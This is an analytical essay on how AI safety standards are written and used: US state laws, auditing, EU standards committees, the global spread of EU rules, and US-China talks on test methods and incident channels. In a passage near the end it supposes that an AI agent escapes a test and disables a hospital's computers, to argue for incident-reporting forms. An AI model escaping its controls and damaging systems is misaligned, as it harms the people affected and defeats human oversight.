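No American law gives frontier developers a presumption of conformity with safety requirements for following a standard. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach using national standards, international standards and industry best practice.

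One developer could write that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 and explain how. Another could write that existing standards don't suit frontier models and that it uses its own methods. Both would probably satisfy this part of the law. But SB 53 also requires developers to follow the framework they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the first developer would be legally bound to follow the standard, while the second, having been less specific, would be bound to very little. The law might therefore encourage vague promises, though customers and journalists can compare them.

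In Texas, complying with a standard can form part of a legal defence. The state's AI act, also in force since January 2026, bans some intentional misuses, such as developing an AI system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that substantially complies with a recognised framework can avoid liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review, but compliance is not enough if someone else finds it first. Recognised frameworks include NIST's guidance on generative AI, which adapts its AI Risk Management Framework.

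The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's document. If federal officials rewrite that document, they also change what a company must do to use the defence, without a vote by the Texas legislature. The White House has already told NIST to remove several subjects from the main framework.

Colorado's AI act of 2024, as first passed, would have given a similar role to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed it in 2025, so it shows how a law can cite a standard but not how companies respond to one.

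| Rule | Role of the standard or code | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | gives a presumption of conformity | the company must prove compliance another way |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | the Code helps to demonstrate compliance | the company must show other adequate means |
| California's SB 53 | the developer must describe its approach to standards | nothing, unless it promised to follow it |
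| Texas's AI act | supports a defence | the company loses one possible defence |

Illinois requires audits, and in 2026 California passed laws on AI auditors.

### What does an auditor check against?

Financial auditors check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, so two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions. Auditors of frontier AI developers have no comparable agreed rules on how safe a model must be.

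Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, list five layers an auditor would need: laws, standards, agreed assessment procedures, tools and metrics for carrying out those procedures, and certification. For fairness, a law would forbid discrimination, a standard would define fairness for a type of system, a procedure would set out how to test it, and software would calculate the result. A certifier could then compare the result with the standard. They found that AI laws often lack agreed assessment procedures. A law that requires an audit of a frontier model skips most of the layers between law and certification.

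The auditor can still check whether a developer kept its own promises. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to delay any model that gives "significant" help to hackers. In tests, a new model breaks into a practice network in 30% of its attempts, and the company releases it. The auditor can confirm that the tests took place and that the right manager approved the release, but whether 30% is significant is a matter of opinion. If the framework had set a limit of 20%, the auditor could have reported a breach. A developer that wants a clean audit therefore has a reason to leave numerical limits out of its framework.

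An auditor can still usefully check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it left out bad results, and who can copy the model's weights. This would expose a dishonest company more easily than a careless one that documents everything accurately. Laws can also require auditors to be independent of the companies that pay them, but an independent auditor still needs to know what result is good enough.

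Professionals can often manage without a complete standard. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of medicine, where standards cover only part of what doctors do and courts ask expert witnesses what a reasonable doctor would have done. Regulators also approve new drugs before patients take them. AI auditors could develop similar habits of judgement, but medicine has had a long time to do this. A court also usually judges one past treatment, whereas an AI auditor may have to judge a new kind of model before anyone has seen it fail.

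The same problem affects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it as a law, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

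The external auditor is the most promising part, because the Code of Practice and SB 53 both rely heavily on self-reporting by companies, to the AI Office under the Code and to the public under SB 53. But there is no agreed safety standard for the auditor to apply. If each company chose its own auditor and criteria, six good reports could each mean something different. A common reporting format would at least make them easier to compare.

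Auditors of high-risk systems in Europe can now work from EN 18286, but it is another standard for how a company runs its processes. They will have to wait for the other standards, and perhaps for court rulings, to judge the harder question of whether a system is accurate or secure enough.

### Are European AI rules spreading?

Supporters of the AI Act hoped for a Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules everywhere or other countries copy them. There is some evidence of this effect. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, and for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It also requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk.

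These countries seem to have copied the AI Act's structure more than its enforcement. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company could pay that more easily than it could change a product. A country can also copy the Act's categories without adopting its standards. A Korean hospital supplier that sells nothing in Europe has no legal reason to buy EN 18286, whose full title includes the phrase "EU AI Act regulatory purposes".

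Other countries have taken different approaches. Japan's 2025 AI law sets no penalties for companies. Canada's proposed law, which had a category of "high-impact" systems, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. India's telecommunications engineers have written their own standard for assessing fairness. Agarwal and Nene use it as an example, though Agarwal works for the department responsible for it. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so other governments can't yet see whether they work.

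California's SB 53 is weaker evidence of European influence than it first appears, because California and the EU probably both built on what developers were already doing. SB 53 became law less than three months after the Code of Practice appeared, and both require leading developers to write safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But 16 companies had already promised to publish such frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, before either document existed. The publication rules also differ. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code's signatories give theirs to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and have to publish only a summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

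Developers' conduct is also mixed. Most of the leading American companies signed the Code, although it is voluntary and their government has been hostile to foreign regulation of American technology. Some of the Code's duties are hard to confine to one region. Protecting a model's weights in Europe is useless if a copy in Texas is left unprotected. Pre-release testing is similar, because if tests cost €30 million, the company pays the same whether it then sells the model only in Europe or in a hundred countries. People outside Europe benefit from these precautions even if their own governments do nothing.

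Other duties are easy to limit to Europe. A provider can label AI-generated pictures only for European users, or keep detailed logs only for European employers. It can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models that handle images. Meta cited uncertainty about the rules, although that dispute was mainly about data protection law.

The EU is therefore likely to have the most influence over frontier developers when a precaution applies to the model itself and the company wants European customers enough to accept the rules. It has much less influence over a company that does not sell there. Chinese developers can release free models from abroad. The AI Act applies to them if they offer the models in Europe, but the Commission would find it hard to withdraw a file that thousands of people have already copied.

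European officials don't seem to be relying on the market alone. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report from November 2026 that the EU had renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after elections weakened Trump in Congress. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The EU had warned that competition was driving companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, more than a year after most leading companies had signed its Code.

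## Who has a say in AI standards, and could rival powers accept the same ones?

Someone would still have to write the technical standards behind the global AI agreement that the EU wants. Most people who write AI standards today work for companies, and the United States, China and Europe want the standards to serve different purposes.

### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people on the committee for its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025), mostly from what they or their colleagues had written on LinkedIn.

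| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete. The European Commission cited more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300, from over 20 countries. The list may also overrepresent consultants, who have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee. But the few national bodies that publish their own lists show a similar pattern. More than half of the British AI committee came from industry, and only two of its 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members were from industry.

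These counts probably understate the influence of the largest firms. CEN and CENELEC give formal votes to countries, but a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make similar points before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, but can help shape it beforehand.

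Smaller organisations may join too, though few can spare the staff. An official on one national committee said about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. An expert from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. EU law gives small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups one funded organisation each to represent them, but these four organisations can't vote.

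The international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has members from more countries than JTC 21. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024), it had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, including Brazil, India and Rwanda. But this apparently doesn't guarantee a wide range of interests. People who had worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominated SC 42 even more than JTC 21.

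More than a thousand people and organisations contributed to drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models over nine months, but here too companies had a strong position, with model providers in a leading role and the others in a supporting one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) mentions concerns that several American providers had privileged access near the end of the drafting.

### Paying to read the rules

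A finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, and it often refers to others that readers also have to buy. Suppose a trade union wants to check whether a company's hiring software follows a standard that costs £200 and relies on four more at the same price. The union would have to spend £1,000 before it could start.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the public interest in reading harmonised standards outweighed the reasons for keeping them behind a paywall, because their legal effects make them part of EU law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety, and the Commission had refused.

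The reasoning should also apply to EN 18286, the AI quality management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026, but it doesn't obviously apply to ISO/IEC 42001, which has no such legal effect in Europe. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard at all.

Free access to standards reduces their publishers' income. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that bodies such as ISO and CEN pay for meetings and quality checks partly by selling standards, and that harmonised ones sell especially well. If they lose that income, they may have to raise membership fees, which would make it harder for small organisations to take part. Governments could cover the shortfall, as American taxpayers do for NIST's encryption standards.

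### Questions of value under a technical name

Critics object to the number of company employees on AI committees, and they also argue that these committees decide moral and political questions while appearing to settle technical ones. The AI Act, for example, requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

The clearest case is a dispute in JTC 21 over the word "risk", which ISO's standards tie to an organisation's own objectives. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects some disabled loan applicants. Fixing it would cost €1 million, but the bank expects to lose only €200,000 from complaints and lost business, so it may decide the risk is worth taking. The AI Act is concerned with the rejected applicants, whose losses the bank's calculation leaves out.

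An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the ISO definition until JTC 21 had to compare it with the AI Act. The Commission agreed that the definition did not fit the Act. American companies had pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard, and the argument delayed the work by more than a year.

Defenders of the system reply that standards need people who know how the technology works, and most of those people are in industry. The Commission called the industry majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that civil society had clearly more experts working on these standards than on those for other safety laws. The procedures also offer some protection, because anyone with a stake in a draft can comment at the public enquiry, even without belonging to a national standards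 body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, has the opposite complaint about politics in committees. Its *AI governance and standards* (2025) warns that some participants use standards projects to promote their own public policy goals. This complaint depends on standards being neutral without those participants. That may be true of a method for counting a program's errors, but a limit on the number of errors is a policy choice no matter who writes it. The argument for leaving standards to experts is therefore strong for test methods and much weaker for limits.

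The process is also less open than claimed, because CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else was at a meeting or whom they work for. When asked about this secrecy, the Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle and part of the same code. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman raised the matter with the Commission's president in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Publishing the names and employers of committee members would take little effort and wouldn't stop anyone from contributing expertise.

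### What the United States, China and Europe want

CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, has two international tasks that are hard to combine. It is supposed to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

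The United States' stated aim of dominance may make other countries less willing to accept its proposals. Distrust after the Dual EC affair had already helped to defeat two NSA ciphers at ISO. A German or Indian delegate who reads CAISI's mandate has a reason to check an American draft more carefully. But the United States has many of the leading developers, so other countries may still prefer an American test that works to waiting for a neutral one.

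China's government has traditionally controlled standards more closely, but the Ada Lovelace Institute describes a newer strategy that gives industry a larger role and brings Chinese standards closer to international ones. The national standardisation outline of October 2021 set a target of converting more than 85% of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025. For AI, official guidelines from July 2024 called for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and for Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones. China therefore wants to adopt international standards and help write new ones, which is a more promising approach than making its own standards compulsory, as it tried to do with WAPI.

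Chinese companies already have some influence at ISO and IEC. In early 2025 an executive from Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, while ANSI, the American standards body, ran its secretariat. ITU is more political because its core members are governments. Fort notes that critics blame weak procedures there for poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some large American companies have left. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese firms were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Such proposals matter most in countries that lack the experts to write their own rules and tend to adopt ITU's.

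In its domestic standards, China has gone further than most countries in setting pass marks for AI. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for generative AI services, and they became a national standard in 2025. Under the 2024 text, testers put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

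This shows that a government can set numerical limits for a chatbot if it is willing to decide what counts as a good answer. But unacceptable content under the test includes anything that violates "core socialist values", so a model could fail for discussing Chinese politics frankly. Few democracies could adopt the test as it stands. TC260's broader AI safety framework has more in common with Western ones and covers dangers such as losing control of a system.

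Europe wants standards that serve its own law. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the committee's official purpose is to support "primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the EU also sought to reduce foreign influence by giving national standards bodies more power. But this does little to restrain multinational companies, which can join those bodies through their European offices.

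Europe's aim conflicts with its practice of copying international standards. In 2023, 35% of CEN's standards came directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's from IEC. The ICC wants regional AI standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible, so that companies don't have to comply twice. If JTC 21 follows that advice, its standards will be easier for the rest of the world to accept, but they may not protect people as the AI Act requires. Standards it writes itself will fit the law better but be less useful to countries without a similar law.

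### What countries already share

The definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 are the least controversial success. *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025) shows that German standards writers use its definition of an AI system, and NIST drew on ISO/IEC's terms for its AI Risk Management Framework. Such agreement is easy because nobody has to change a product, although the argument over "risk" shows that even a definition can favour one side.

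Government testers have also begun to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published testing guidance in July 2026. Its founders set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. The founders, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

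In 2025, members of the network jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy, and used both people and another AI model to judge the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the kind of harm. A model that passes a test in English may therefore be less safe in Swahili, which gives Kenya a practical reason to help design the tests.

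Chinese and Western experts also work together outside the network. A researcher at Renmin University in Beijing and another at Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors included Huawei, Alibaba and the British Standards Institution. The report calls for coordinated evaluations and incident reporting, but it doesn't represent any government's position.

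### The US–China dialogue

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls.

The two governments tried again in 2026. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that China confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue a few days later.

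On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports, though the two announcements were otherwise nearly the same in content. Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept its own, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The different names did no harm here, but a standard on incidents would need both sides to define "incident" the same way.

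Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

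Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Afterwards Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a useful political promise but not a standard, because it doesn't define "major" or "involved" and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

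The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the meeting. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and China had objected. The dialogue has so far continued despite this dispute, but it hasn't produced a common test or reporting format.

### What became of Fort's proposal

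Fort suggested in 2024 that AI safety institutes could help write standards in three groups at once. A small group of American allies would work on tests and safety thresholds. The United States and China would agree on trust-building measures, such as plans for responding to incidents. All countries would work through SC 42 on terminology and on making systems work together, with the institutes advising their national delegations. The small group would work faster than SC 42 but have less legitimacy, because it would look like a club of rich countries.

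*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposed a treaty, repeated the idea that the institutes could serve as advisers. But governments then changed the institutes' purpose. The American institute, now called CAISI, has a mandate to seek dominance. The institutes' network dropped "safety" from its name and set no common thresholds in its guidance.

Fort was more accurate about the United States and China, since an incident channel closely resembles her example. But presidents and the Treasury Secretary arranged it, whereas she had imagined the American institute negotiating with a Chinese counterpart.

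### What rivals could share, and what they dispute

The subjects that rivals could standardise differ in how much each side would have to give up.

| Subject | What each side would give up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | almost nothing | words such as "risk" can contain policy choices |
| Test methods | little, if each side runs the tests at home | some test questions could help attackers |
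| Incident formats | some information about failures | governments may not hear of incidents themselves |
| Thresholds | possibly a technological lead | different values, and one side reaches the limit first |
| Inspection | access to models, data or computers | fear of spying |

American and Chinese institutes could compare test methods without sharing their countries' most secret models by each testing the same open-weight model at home. If the Americans found that it completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks and the Chinese found 60%, they could look for the reason in their software, time limits or scoring. They would need to keep the most dangerous questions secret, but could still agree on how to run a test and report the result. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Shanghai AI Lab already has its own evaluations for extreme risks.

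A format for reporting incidents could be a short form giving the time, the systems affected, whether the AI is still active and whom to call. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, a message within minutes could help the hospital and show Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The form wouldn't have to reveal how the model works.

Governments can only report incidents they know about, however. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Of the 24 countries examined in the World Internet Conference report, fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting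 incidents and near misses.

Limits on the models themselves are harder to agree on, because they don't affect both sides equally. In July 2026 CAISI judged a leading Chinese model to be about four months behind American ones at cyberattacks. If both countries agreed to stop at a certain level of skill, American developers would reach it first and have to wait while Chinese ones caught up. China could suspect that the Americans had chosen the level to preserve their lead.

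China might accept a limit in exchange for better chips, but the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any such deal. The November restrictions suggest that the US government isn't considering one.

Inspection requires the most trust. American and Chinese companies are unlikely to give each other's governments access to their model weights. Inspectors could instead watch the agreed tests without copying anything. But the developer would control the computers, so the inspectors would need a way to check that the model being tested was the one the company actually used.
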